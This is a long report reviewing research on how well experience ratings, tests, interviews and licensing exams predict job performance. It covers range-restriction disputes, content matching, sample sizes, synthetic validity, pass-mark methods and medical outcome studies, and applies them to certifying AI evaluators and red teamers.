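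| Method | Studies | People | Corrected validity | Also in top half on the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 81 | 6,362 | .11 | 54% |
| Tasks | 10 | 991 | .15 | 55% |
| KSAs | 16 | 3,168 | .20 | 56% |
| Behavioural consistency | 15 | 1,148 | .45 | 65% |

The result for points is the best supported, because it has the most data and other studies have found similar results. An earlier study of 52 job titles at the US Veterans Administration found an average correlation of .10 before any correction. Raters who award points agree closely, with reliabilities from .76 to 1.00, because they mostly count months and diplomas, but those counts are only weakly related to how well someone works.

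There is less evidence on task checklists. In 1985 McDaniel and Schmidt reported a validity of .32 from nine studies. But three of those studies measured success by asking colleagues how well they expected people to perform in future, which meant checking one prediction against another. When Schneider excluded those three, the validity fell to about .16.

The .20 for KSAs comes from a version called the Illinois job element method. Schneider had doubts about similar figures in the 1985 analysis, because Illinois used several assessments together and he could not tell whether the correlations belonged to the KSA rating alone. OPM staff had also argued that .20 was about the most anyone could expect. They thought that ratings of experience were unlikely to correlate above .40 with the KSAs themselves, and that KSAs were unlikely to correlate above .50 with performance:

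.40 × .50 = .20.

Multiplying the two assumes that the ratings predict performance only through the KSAs. A form that also reflects diligence or clear writing could predict performance better.

Behavioural consistency has the highest validity, but a large part of the .45 may come from the corrections. In the 1985 analysis, which covered 10 studies and 614 people, the average correlation for this method was .24 before correction and .49 afterwards. Unlike a checklist, the method asks about behaviours that distinguish the best workers and has other people judge the answers. The pooled results do not separate the effects of these two differences, so an employer who only adds an essay question to an ordinary task list has no good reason to expect a validity of .45.

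Lyons (1992), in *Validity of Three E&E Rating Methods*, followed 1,399 new federal employees in 10 white-collar jobs. The government had used points to select people for three of the jobs, KSA ratings for four and behavioural consistency for three. Lyons compared the employees' scores with supervisors' ratings of their work. Points did not predict performance at any level. Overall, Lyons found moderate support for the validity of education and experience ratings in jobs for fully trained staff but not in entry-level jobs.

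For the four jobs that used KSA ratings, Schneider reports correlations of .05 and .06 at entry level and .21 and .41 at the full-performance level. The .41 correlation comes from only 50 people, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about .15 to .62. A difference between the levels is plausible, because applicants for trainee posts have had little chance to do the work. This difference suggests these ratings would be least useful for choosing people new to AI evaluation.

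### Why checklists predict poorly

Anderson, Warner and Spencer (1982) gave self-rating forms that included some fictional tasks to 351 applicants for 13 kinds of job. Schneider reports that 45% of the applicants inflated their experience to some degree. The correlation between inflation and the total examination score was .61, so an employer who hired the top scorers would have favoured people who exaggerated. Applicants, with a job at stake, have more reason to exaggerate than the clerks in the study by Morgeson and colleagues, who endorsed fictitious items even though they had little to gain.

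OPM recommends that employers tell applicants their answers will be verified, then verify them and adjust the scores. Schneider lists similar remedies but warns that nobody had yet shown that they work.

Honest applicants can also misjudge their skills because they may not know where they fall in the full range of proficiency, as the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board notes in *Evaluating Job Applicants* (2014). Even for typing, which is easy to observe, self-ratings had a median correlation of only .36 with typing tests in one early study that Schneider describes. Red teamers' skill is harder to self-assess because they cannot count the failures they missed.

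Even an accurate checklist would not distinguish skill from exposure. Schneider imagines two employees who start the same job at the same time. After three years, one has produced excellent work and several improvements, and the other has barely avoided dismissal. A form that records only which tasks they have done gives them the same score. Some checklists also have applicants report how well they did each task, which addresses this problem but gives them more room to exaggerate.

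Years of experience predict performance best early in a career. In a separate 1988 analysis, McDaniel, Schmidt and Hunter found that length of experience correlated .49 with performance in groups averaging less than three years in the job, and .15 in groups averaging more than 12. This may be weak support for counting applicants' years of experience in a field as young as AI red teaming, because the analysis included experience people gained with their current employer, which applicants do not yet have.

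In *Training and Experience (T & E) Evaluations*, OPM says that the content of rating schedules is often highly representative of the job, but that scores on them generally do not relate well to performance. Both can be true because a good job analysis can make the list accurate without making the items an applicant ticks an accurate measure of skill.

### Tests and interviews

Employers can also ask applicants to show what they know or can do. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. A job knowledge test covers facts and methods used in the work, and in a work sample test applicants do part of the job. A cognitive ability test measures general reasoning and requires no knowledge of the job.

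For many years, psychologists relied on a summary of these methods by Schmidt and Hunter (1998). Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, lowered most of its figures. They also estimated how much validity varies between settings. The last column gives the value they expect validity to exceed in about 90% of settings.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Low-end value |
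|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge tests | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work sample tests | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Cognitive ability tests | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 | −.01 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 |

Structured interviews have the highest average, but their results vary more than those of any other method in the table. An employer who wants to avoid a very poor result might prefer a job knowledge test or a work sample. Sackett and colleagues note that both make sense only for people who already have some training. That would usually be true of applicants for an auditor's certificate, though not of trainees.

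These methods still need a job analysis to supply their content. According to a summary published by SIOP, the new estimates match many practitioners' experience that interviews work well when they draw on detailed job analysis and the interviewers are well trained. A task list may therefore be more useful for writing questions than as a form for applicants to fill in.

The estimates fell for different reasons. For experience, Schmidt and Hunter had used employees' time in their current job, while the .07 comes from a newer analysis of relevant experience before hiring. An employer reading an application needs the newer figure, which is close to zero. For work samples, Sackett and colleagues replaced a 1974 review with a meta-analysis of 54 studies. The estimate for cognitive ability tests fell mainly because of a change in statistical corrections, which other psychologists dispute.

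### The dispute over range restriction

Researchers can compare test scores with job performance only for people who were hired. If an employer tests 200 applicants and hires the 100 with the highest scores, the other 100 never get a performance rating. The scores of those hired vary less than the scores of all 200, which makes the correlation between scores and performance smaller. Psychologists call this range restriction.

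The standard correction needs a ratio, U, which is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among the people hired, measured as standard deviations. If r is the correlation among the people hired, the estimate for all applicants is

corrected r = U × r ÷ √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²).

Suppose r is .30. If the employer chose the top half of applicants by their scores on this test alone, U is about 1.67 and the corrected correlation is .46. Now suppose the employer chose the top half by another method, such as an interview, whose results correlate .50 with the test. The range of test scores then narrows only slightly, so U is about 1.09 and the corrected correlation is .32.

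Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers often used the large correction when they should have used the small one. Most studies of hiring tests are concurrent, meaning that researchers give the test to current employees who were hired some other way. But U is usually known only for predictive studies, in which researchers test applicants and follow them into the job. Many meta-analysts took U from a few predictive studies and applied it to every study, including the concurrent ones. In one European meta-analysis of cognitive ability tests, about 78% of the studies used current employees. The researchers still applied a U of 1.61 to every study, which helped to raise the average correlation from .29 to .62.

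The best-known figure for cognitive ability, .51, has a similar history. The average correlation in the original studies was .28. John Hunter raised it to .36 to allow for disagreement between supervisors, then to .51 for range restriction. He had no data on applicants, so he estimated the spread of their scores by combining the scores of workers in many different jobs, which gave a U of about 1.5. Sackett and colleagues calculate that restriction this severe would occur only if employers had been very selective and had hired people using another method that correlated .80 or more with the test, which they consider implausible. Where they had no trustworthy value of U, they did not correct for range restriction.

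Oh, Le and Roth (2023) challenged this reasoning in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale*. A later commentary, *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, objects that the claim of small effects rests on simulated data and cites contrary evidence from Oh and colleagues. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (2023), co-written by the psychologist Deniz Ones, similarly objects that Sackett and colleagues did not use real data to find out how much range restriction occurs in concurrent studies of each method.

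Critics also cite research in which the spread of cognitive test scores among employees was about 70% of the spread among applicants. If that applied to all the studies, the formula would raise Sackett and colleagues' .31 to about .42. Another objection is that Hunter's .51 was for medium-complexity jobs, while the newer estimate averages over jobs of every kind. An average that includes many simple jobs may understate how well reasoning tests predict performance in demanding work such as AI evaluation.

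Sackett and colleagues replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they support correction whenever researchers have the necessary information, but that published studies often don't report how the employees were hired. In their original article, they had also assumed the most range restriction they considered plausible and made a larger allowance for errors in performance ratings. Together, these assumptions raised the estimated validity of cognitive ability tests only to .36.

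Sackett and colleagues have the better case against applying one value of U to every study, since the two kinds of study clearly differ. Their critics are right that making no correction is also an assumption. U was only 1.06 in 264 later studies of the same cognitive test that Hunter analysed, which supports Sackett's position, but only for that test. The validity of cognitive ability tests is therefore uncertain, probably between .31 and the low .40s.

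The dispute also affects behavioural consistency. Sackett and colleagues declined to use Schmidt and Hunter's figure of .45 for this method because they traced it to five studies in a 1979 government report that they could not obtain, so they could not check the corrections. McDaniel, Schmidt and Hunter also report .45, but from 15 studies, so that objection does not rule out their figure. However, their figure also depends on large corrections.

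A more cautious estimate starts from the uncorrected .24 in the 1985 analysis. Sackett and colleagues usually divide by √.60 to allow for errors in supervisors' ratings, which gives about .31, so behavioural consistency would predict about as well as a cognitive ability test. The true figure could be higher. Employers sometimes select people by their behavioural consistency scores, as the government did for three of the jobs Lyons studied, and a correction for range restriction is then justified. Points remain a poor predictor under any of these assumptions.

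### Old studies and supervisors' opinions

Nearly all the research on scoring applicants against lists is more than 30 years old, and much of it concerns government jobs. The methods have changed little since then. Raters who use a behavioural consistency form rely on applicants to describe their own achievements, but applicants can now ask a language model to write a persuasive account. If a model could have written Dana's story about the complaint letter, the raters have more reason to call the person she named.

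The studies also define good performance mostly by supervisors' ratings of someone's work. Sackett and colleagues use .60 as a typical reliability for these ratings and cite an earlier finding that supervisors agree less about complex jobs (.48) than simple ones (.60). Other researchers use .52 as the typical figure. Schneider adds that supervisors of technical or medical staff often have difficulty appraising them. For example, the manager of a red team may see how many reports someone files without knowing which attacks were difficult.

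Correcting for unreliable ratings allows for random disagreement between supervisors but not for a bias they share. An applicant who describes modest achievements impressively may later impress a manager in the same way, and in the study this would count as evidence that the method works. For AI red teamers, a better test would compare their application scores with the number and seriousness of the planted faults they later find.

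## Studies of whether matching a test to the job makes it predict better

Employers pay for a job analysis partly because they expect it to give them tests that predict performance better. Some researchers have checked whether tests of the skills that experts rate as important predict performance better than tests of other skills. Others have compared tests built on a job analysis with tests built without one. The results conflict, mostly because the researchers studied different kinds of test.

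### Importance ratings and the validity of personality tests

Weekley and colleagues used 48 validation studies from 25 organisations. In the job analyses, 1,533 job holders and supervisors rated from 1 to 5 how important personality traits such as initiative and self-control were for a job. Separately, about 12,000 employees filled in a personality questionnaire, and their supervisors rated their work on forms used only for the research.

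The studies covered four job families. Within each family, Weekley and colleagues averaged the importance ratings for each trait and calculated how well scores on that trait predicted performance. They then correlated these two measures across the traits. A high correlation means that the traits experts rated as more important tended to predict performance better.

| Job family | Studies | Traits | Correlation | Correlation without one trait |
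|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop staff | 12 | 20 | .49 | .32 |
| Shop managers | 15 | 21 | .50 | .30 |
| Customer service staff | 10 | 16 | .56 | .16 |
| Sales professionals | 11 | 18 | −.02 | .09 |

The four correlations average .38, a respectable result for a method that psychologists had mostly accepted without evidence. But each correlation is based on only 16 to 21 traits, and the 95% confidence interval for shop managers runs from about .09 to .77.

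The last column is a recalculation from the trait averages that Weekley and colleagues published. It leaves out independence for the two kinds of shop job and persuasion for customer service staff, whose questionnaires did not cover independence. In both kinds of shop job, experts rated independence the least important trait, and it was the only one with a negative validity. In customer service, persuasion had the lowest importance rating and the lowest validity. Dropping the trait that best fits a pattern will always weaken the pattern, so the lower figures are not better estimates. Still, the drop suggests that the experts were good at spotting a trait that hardly matters and much worse at ranking the rest. For shop managers, they rated self-control slightly more important than attention to detail (4.46 against 4.33), but attention to detail had three times the validity (.24 against .08).

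The experts' ratings may also have varied too little, because nearly every trait sounds desirable. The average rating across all traits and studies was 4.22 out of 5. Some organisations had left the lowest-rated traits out of their validation studies. Weekley and colleagues point out that both problems would make the correlations smaller than they should be.

The researchers suspect that matching the test to the job didn't work for sales because the jobs had too little in common. Some salespeople closed a deal in one conversation and others over many meetings, and prices ranged from $100 to $100,000. Some looked for new customers while others sold more to existing ones. If these jobs reward different traits, the average rating describes none of them well. A single list of skills for all AI evaluators would carry the same risk.

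### Which raters were most accurate

Weekley and colleagues had validities to compare with the ratings, so they could measure the experts' accuracy rather than their agreement. Supervisors' ratings correlated .43 with validity on average, and job holders' ratings .29. Ratings from people who said they knew the job "extremely well" correlated .40 with validity, compared with .22 for everyone else. Neither longer service in the job or industry nor removing extreme ratings improved accuracy.

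Supervisors did not do better in every job. Among shop managers, the job holders did better, at .50 against .35. Still, there is good reason to expect supervisors to do well, because they see several people do the same job and can notice what separates the good from the bad, and because they are less tempted to describe themselves. A certifying body for AI evaluators could therefore give more weight to people who lead evaluation teams, and need not reserve panel places for the longest-serving practitioners. However, most of the jobs in these studies were tightly scripted, and evaluators who choose their own methods may have several ways to succeed.

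Earlier studies of the same question had found little evidence of a link. Ostroff and Schmitt (1987) looked at six dimensions of an in-basket exercise, in which candidates work through a manager's incoming papers, and found no relationship between how essential experts considered a dimension and how well it predicted performance. Carrier, Dalessio and Brown (1990) tried the same with interview questions in three samples and found a positive relationship in only one. However, Weekley and colleagues recalculated the relationship from two other published studies of personality traits and got correlations of .38 and .42. Almost all the encouraging evidence is therefore about personality.

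An important skill can also have low validity without any error by the experts. In one example from Weekley and colleagues, experts rated numerical reasoning as important for professional accountants but said that it did little to separate good accountants from poor ones. The firms hired from top university programmes, so nearly everyone they employed could reason well with numbers. An employer choosing among such graduates learns little from testing their numerical reasoning. A certifying body, however, may have to examine people who never went through those programmes, and a minimum standard should include the skills that every competent practitioner has.

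### Murphy's case against content matching

Murphy (2009) argues in *Content Validation Is Useful for Many Things* that matching a test's content to a job's content has little or no effect on how well the test predicts performance. He accepts that matching makes tests easier to defend in court and more acceptable to test takers.

His main argument is statistical. Most selection tests correlate positively with one another and with job performance, a pattern called positive manifold. People who do well on a verbal reasoning test, for instance, tend to do well on an arithmetic test. If two tests rank candidates in nearly the same order, it makes little difference which one an employer uses.

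Suppose a certifying body is choosing between two tests for AI evaluators. One matches the job: candidates look for faults in transcripts of a model's answers. It has a validity of .40. The other is a set of logic puzzles, which predicts performance only through its overlap with the transcript test. The validity of the puzzles is then .40 multiplied by c, the correlation between the two tests. If the body puts both scores on the same scale and adds them together, the validity of the total is

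(validity of transcripts + validity of puzzles) ÷ √(2 + 2c).

| Correlation between the tests (c) | Transcripts | Puzzles | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| .70 | .40 | .28 | .37 |
| .40 | .40 | .16 | .33 |
| .10 | .40 | .04 | .30 |

When the tests correlate at .70, choosing the wrong one does limited harm. About 63% of the top half of scorers on the transcript test would also be in the top half on the job, compared with 59% for the puzzles. When the tests correlate at .10, the figure for the puzzles drops to 51%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Using both tests can be sensible when nobody knows which is better, because the total score's correlation with job performance never falls below .30 in the table.

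Employers often combine several tests into a battery, which narrows the difference in validity between matched and unmatched testing. If every test correlates .50 with every other, two separate batteries of five tests correlate .83. (The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result.) On the same assumptions as before, if a matched battery had a validity of .40, an unmatched one would have a validity of .33.

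Psychologists had already reached Murphy's conclusion for tests of cognitive ability. Peterson and colleagues, for example, found that general combinations of the US armed forces' aptitude tests usually predicted performance about as well as combinations designed for a particular job. *Positive Manifold Limits the Relevance of Content-Matching Strategies* (2009), by Murphy, Dzieweczynski and Zhang, extended the argument to interview ratings, questionnaires about candidates' backgrounds, knowledge tests and work samples. They concluded that almost all possible combinations of tests predict performance about equally well when the available tests correlate positively with one another and with performance.

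Murphy and three colleagues then tested the use of expert judgement directly in *Subject Matter Expert Judgments Regarding the Relative Importance of Competencies* (2013). In two independent samples, they compared test batteries chosen to cover the skills that experts had rated most important with randomly chosen batteries of about the same size. The batteries based on expert ratings predicted performance no better than the random ones, or than batteries the researchers had put together to match the job as badly as possible.

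This result is the strongest evidence against the idea that better importance ratings will produce a better test. It applies to choosing among existing, intercorrelated tests, so it does not show what happens when a job analysis leads an organisation to write a test that would not otherwise exist, such as the transcript test.

### Replies to Murphy

In *“Content” Still Belongs With “Validity”*, one of twelve commentaries published with Murphy's article, Tonowski objects that Murphy separates job-relatedness from validity in a way that fits neither psychological nor legal usage. Content also helps to establish what a test measures, which is part of what psychologists mean by validity. Tonowski writes that for many people outside psychology, a correlation with performance is neither necessary nor sufficient. A government that relies on an auditor's report would probably not accept an auditor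 who had passed only a set of logic puzzles, even if puzzle scores predicted good audits.

Tonowski also argues that some testing depends on differences in content, so the content must be relevant to the job. Specialised knowledge tests and work samples are the most likely cases. Murphy and his colleagues included both in their argument, but only where they correlate positively with the other tests, and that depends on who takes them. If half the candidates were statisticians who had never attacked a computer system and half were security testers who had never calculated a confidence interval, scores on a statistics test and a hacking test could easily correlate negatively. People come to AI evaluation from very different fields, so a certifying body would have to measure these correlations before it could rely on Murphy's argument.

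In his reply, *Is Content-Related Evidence Useful in Validating Selection Tests?*, Murphy says that "content validity" has many different meanings and that it helps to ask which inference someone wants to draw. He also thinks content-based methods still need research, partly because practitioners use them so often.

The two sides agree on more than their articles' titles suggest. Weekley and colleagues note that Murphy made an exception for personality tests, which often correlate only weakly with one another. Their finding about personality traits is therefore compatible with his findings about batteries of ability tests. They mainly disagree about how many useful tests fall under the exception, and about whether the word "validity" should cover only prediction.

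A certifying body has a further reason to care about a test's content, because it makes a claim about each person who passes, while Murphy's argument concerns averages across candidates. If scores on logic puzzles and a test of statistical knowledge are jointly normal and correlate .70, a quarter of the people in the top half on the puzzles are in the bottom half on statistics. An employer may tolerate this if the average hire is good, but a certificate stating that its holders can calculate the uncertainty of a test result would be false for many of them.

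How well a test predicts performance also depends on how performance is measured. Rojon, McDowall and Saunders (2015), in *The relationship between traditional selection assessments and workplace performance criteria specificity*, found that ability and personality tests predict specific parts of performance substantially better than they predict overall performance. A single overall rating can obscure how well a test of report writing predicts the quality of reports, so studies that rely on such ratings could miss some of the benefit of matching a test's content to the job. In AI evaluation, it would be worth recording separately whether someone notices faults, analyses results correctly and reports them clearly.

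### Tests built with and without a job analysis

Other studies compare whole tests by how they were developed. In a meta-analysis of employment interviews, Wiesner and Cronshaw (1988) found higher validity when interviewers used a formal job analysis to write their questions.

McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994), in *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, pooled 245 validity coefficients covering 86,311 people. They found that an interview's validity depends on whether it covers how candidates would act in a given situation, their job-related experience, or their psychological traits. This is evidence that content matters, although interviews with different content may also differ in how carefully employers plan and score them.

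For personality tests, the usual evidence is a 1991 meta-analysis by Tett, Jackson and Rothstein, which found higher validity where researchers had used a job analysis to choose the traits. Other psychologists later identified four technical errors in how it compared groups of studies, so it is weak support on its own. Weekley and colleagues also cite meta-analyses of job knowledge tests and of situational judgement tests, which ask candidates to choose a response to a problem at work. Those meta-analyses also suggest that matching a test to the job makes it predict better.

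None of these comparisons randomly assigned test developers to do or skip a job analysis. Weekley and colleagues suggest an alternative explanation, that competent developers both build good tests and carry out job analyses, so their tests might have been just as good without the analysis. A developer who takes the trouble to interview job holders probably also trains the interviewers and tries out the questions.

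A fair experiment would give several teams of similar skill the same budget to write a test for AI evaluators. Half the teams, chosen at random, would receive a full job analysis, and the others would receive only a job title and a short description. Researchers could then give all the tests to the same evaluators and compare how well the scores predicted their job performance. The experiment would need many evaluators, and with only a few teams, one talented test writer could decide the result.

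### How many people a direct study needs

The most convincing evidence for a test would come from the occupation itself, but small occupations rarely have enough people for a validation study. Suppose the true correlation between a test and performance is r, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people they need is approximately

n = (2.80 ÷ artanh r)² + 3.

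The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the significance level, and 0.84, which sets the 80% chance. The inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh, puts correlations on a scale where sampling error is nearly the same for all of them. For r = .30, artanh r is .310 and n is 85; for r = .20, n is 194.

These figures apply only if performance is measured without error. If the measure has a reliability of .52, which Weekley and colleagues used for one supervisor's ratings, the expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by √.52 (about .72). A true correlation of .30 would then appear as about .22, and one of .20 as about .14.

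| True correlation | People needed with a perfect measure of performance | People needed with supervisors' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| .30 | 85 | 166 |
| .20 | 194 | 376 |

If only people who score in the top half work in the job, the narrower range of scores lowers the observed correlation again. Detecting a true correlation of .30 would then take roughly 450 people. This is another reason to run the study while uncertified people can still work as auditors.

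Suppose a certifying body goes ahead with the 30 evaluators who agree to take part and uses supervisors' ratings to measure their performance. If the true correlation is .30, the study has only about a 20% chance of detecting it. With 30 people, a correlation has to reach about .36 to be statistically significant, so any significant positive result would exaggerate the test's validity.

Measuring performance more reliably is often easier than finding more people to study. If two supervisors rate each evaluator independently, the reliability of their average rises from .52 to about .68, and the number of evaluators needed to detect a true correlation of .30 falls from 166 to about 126. Researchers could also combine small studies from several organisations, as Weekley and colleagues did, if the organisations use the same test and define good performance in the same way. A single small study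 is still worth publishing with its confidence interval, because others can add to it later.

### Borrowing evidence from other jobs

Synthetic validity is a way to estimate how well a test would work in a job that has too few people to study. The analyst divides the job into components, gathers evidence on each component from other jobs that share it, and combines the results. In *Validation Is Like Motor Oil*, Johnson, Steel and colleagues (2010) argue that this is the best approach in many situations, although few practitioners use or understand it.

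They describe two main techniques. Job component validity starts with a large set of jobs that psychologists have already analysed with the same standard questionnaire. A statistical model relates the questionnaire's results to a test's validity, or to job holders' scores on it, and the analyst enters the new job's results to get a prediction. With a job requirements matrix, the analyst records which tests predict which components of work, then assembles a battery of tests for the components that make up the new job.

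For instance, suppose that AI auditing has three equally important components: searching for faults, analysing data and writing reports. Larger studies of security testers, statisticians and financial auditors show that a reasoning test correlates .20 with the quality of fault-finding, .30 with data analysis and .10 with report writing. Suppose also that performance on any two of the components correlates at .50. The test's estimated validity for the whole job is the sum of its three correlations divided by the standard deviation of the combined performance score:

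(.20 + .30 + .10) ÷ √(3 + 6 × .50) = .60 ÷ 2.45 = .24.

These numbers are all invented, but the calculation shows that the analyst needs to know how the components correlate, because people who are good at one part of the job may or may not be good at the others. If the components were unrelated, the estimate would rise to .35. Researchers who have studied each component in a different occupation cannot observe these correlations, since nobody in their data does all three kinds of work.

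The method also assumes that a component stays the same from one job to another. "Searching for faults" covers looking for weaknesses in a company's network and looking for harmful behaviour in a language model, but only the second involves a system whose answers can change when a question is rephrased. Defining the component more broadly makes evidence easier to find but less relevant. The job analyst must judge how broad the definition should be, so an error in the original job analysis carries over into the estimate.

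Tonowski suggests that Murphy's argument may matter more for synthetic validity than for content validity. If general reasoning tests predict performance about equally well in many jobs, analysts can borrow evidence from almost any of those jobs, and dividing the job into components adds little. Components are more useful for specialised tests, whose validity is more likely to depend on the work, but other occupations offer the least evidence about those tests.

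Johnson and colleagues propose a database covering jobs across the American economy, which anyone could use to estimate the validity of tests for a new occupation. It could help with the parts of AI auditing that resemble established work, such as checking records and interviewing staff. It would help little with drawing out a model's full ability or recognising that a model has cheated on a test, so researchers would still have to collect data on those tasks from people who test AI models.

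## Records from medicine, accounting and security testing

Licensing boards have to decide who is good enough before anyone has seen the candidates work unsupervised. They usually survey practitioners, ask a panel of experts to recommend a pass mark, and justify the exam by its content. In medicine, researchers have also followed thousands of doctors into practice and compared their exam scores with complaints and patient deaths. Accounting and security testing add evidence about years of education and lists of skills, two common alternatives to an exam.

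### From a practice analysis to a pass mark

*Validity for Licensing Tests*, from the American testing organisation ETS, describes how the organisation builds the Praxis exams for new teachers. A committee of teachers and teacher trainers drafts a list of the knowledge and skills that the job requires. In a large survey, other educators then rate how important each item is. These two steps make up the practice analysis. The committee uses the survey results to plan the test, and other committees write and review the questions.

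Surveys of separate tasks can miss the thinking that connects them. Margolis and colleagues describe an alternative, the professional practice model, which starts from the problems that practitioners solve. In medicine, an analyst might draw a grid of settings, such as the emergency department, against competencies, such as communication, and list the relevant tasks in each cell. A grid for AI auditing could separate tests of a public product from work inside a developer's offices, where interviewing staff and reading internal records matter more.

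The board then needs a pass mark. Most boards use some form of the Angoff method, in which experts picture a candidate who is only just competent and estimate, for every question, the chance that such a candidate would answer correctly. Here is an invented example for a five-question test of AI evaluators:

| Question | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a sample size | .90 | .80 | .85 |
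| Interpret a confidence interval | .70 | .60 | .80 |
| Recognise a faulty grader | .60 | .50 | .70 |
| Find cheating in a transcript | .50 | .40 | .60 |
| State a test's limits | .80 | .70 | .75 |
| Total | 3.50 | 3.00 | 3.70 |

Each total is the score the expert expects from a barely competent candidate. The average is 3.4 out of 5, so the panel would recommend a pass mark of 68%. Expert B alone would have set it at 60% and Expert C at 74%.

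Experts find this task difficult. Margolis and colleagues warn that people who qualified long ago may no longer have a clear idea of what new candidates know and may expect too much of them. In a young occupation, some experts may never have worked with anyone they would call barely competent.

Boards can check the result with the Hofstee method, which asks panelists for the lowest and highest pass marks and failure rates they would accept. Suppose they would accept pass marks from 60% to 75% and failure rates from 10% to 40%. The analyst draws a straight line from the lowest mark and highest failure rate to the highest mark and lowest failure rate, then finds where it crosses a curve showing the percentage of candidates who would fail at each pass mark. If 28% of candidates scored below 66%, the line and curve cross at a pass mark of 66%. The panel can then compare this with the 68% from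 the Angoff method and reconsider its estimates. NBCRNA's *Standard Setting Process* describes how the American certifying body for nurse anaesthetists used both methods. The certifying body's governing body can adjust the panel's recommendation before ratifying it.

Panelists may also have a stake in where the pass mark is set. According to Margolis and colleagues, established practitioners may want a high mark because it limits competition, while trainers may want a low one because their students' results reflect on them. One remedy is to give experienced practitioners, recently qualified ones and educators the same number of places on the panel. The final decision is still a matter of policy. For the Praxis exams, each state receives the panel's recommendation and sets its own pass mark.

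### The argument for content evidence

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three professional associations, is the main American guidance on what makes a test acceptable. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced a committee to revise the 2014 edition. According to that edition, as quoted by ETS, validation of credentialing tests "depends mainly on content-related evidence", which is often experts' judgement that the questions adequately represent the occupation.

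The *Standards* give two reasons for putting less weight on correlations with performance. First, a credentialing exam is only supposed to provide evidence that candidates have the knowledge, skills and judgement that effective work requires, not to predict how one person will do in a particular job. Second, boards generally have no performance measures for people who failed. Mehrens, in *Assessing the Quality of Teacher Assessment Tests*, adds that a licence concerns the minimum competence needed to protect clients from harm, and he considers content evidence most appropriate for that purpose.

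The first reason is weaker than it seems, because a board that says its exam covers what effective work requires is making a claim about performance, even if it doesn't predict how any one candidate will do. If people who lacked the knowledge on the board's list worked just as well as those who had it, the list would be wrong, no matter how many experts had approved it.

In his account of validity, Michael Kane separates the accuracy of a score, its generalisation to other questions of the same kind, its extrapolation to real work, and the decision someone bases on it. Exam boards have good methods for the first two. Extrapolation is much harder to support, and most of the best attempts come from medicine.

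### Exam scores and complaints about doctors

In the early 1990s the Medical Council of Canada added a practical exam to its written one. Candidates moved through 20 cases in which actors or other trained people played patients, and doctors graded the candidates. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed all 3,424 doctors who took this exam between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, regulators had received 1,116 complaints about these doctors and upheld 696. About 17% of the doctors had at least one upheld complaint.

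The researchers calculated how much the rate of upheld complaints changed when a score was two standard deviations lower. They adjusted for the doctor's sex, speciality, province and country of training.

| Part of the exam | Format | Relative complaint rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Practical | 1.38 | 1.18–1.62 |
| Taking histories and examining patients | Practical | 0.98 | 0.83–1.16 |
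| Problem solving | Practical, with written answers | 1.02 | 0.88–1.19 |
| Medical knowledge | Multiple choice | 1.25 | 1.03–1.50 |
| Clinical decisions | Written cases | 1.51 | 1.25–1.84 |

Low communication scores were associated with 38% more complaints, but scores on two other parts of the practical exam had no detectable relationship with complaints. Low reliability in those two scores does not explain the difference, because the communication score was the least reliable of the three (.41, compared with .66 for histories and examinations).

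The written cases did best. They tested only the steps in each case where doctors tend to make mistakes that could affect the patient, and Tamblyn and colleagues think this may explain the result. An exam for AI evaluators could likewise concentrate on errors that change a conclusion, such as tuning prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. A realistic exercise may reveal less if most of its marks are for routine steps.

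The effects are useful for comparing groups but are weak evidence about individual doctors. Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, or about one every 23 years, compared with 2.51, or about one every 40 years, in the top quarter. Tamblyn and colleagues also looked for a score below which complaints rose sharply, which would have been a natural pass mark for communication, but found no sign of one.

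The study included 52 doctors who never passed the practical exam but received licences while the new rules were coming in. Evidence of how people who fail go on to perform is rare, but at the average rate these doctors would have had only about 10 upheld complaints between them, too few for a useful comparison.

Complaints are an imperfect measure of a doctor's work. Quebec's doctors had fewer than half as many upheld complaints per year as Ontario's, possibly because the two regulators handled complaints differently. The researchers also could not count how many patients each doctor saw. The Medical Council of Canada, which runs the exam, helped pay for the study and employed three of its authors.

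### Exam scores and patient deaths

Norcini and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, studied 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attacks or heart failure. The 2,525 doctors in charge had all trained outside the United States and taken the same part of the US licensing exam. Patients' risk of dying in hospital was about 4% lower for each additional standard deviation in their doctor's score, after adjustments for illness severity and for differences between doctors and hospitals.

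Patients do not choose doctors at random, so doctors with high scores may work in places where patients do better for other reasons. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, which links British doctors' exam results to disciplinary action, points out that Norcini and colleagues implied a causal relationship without discussing causality directly.

A later study, *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025), separated the influence of doctors from that of hospitals. It used records of 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals, again in Pennsylvania. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). Since 2.7% of the patients died, that is a difference of one to two deaths per 1,000 patients. Hospitals accounted for about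 12% of the variation in patients' likelihood of dying, and doctors for about 5%. Three of the four authors work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, whose exam they were evaluating.

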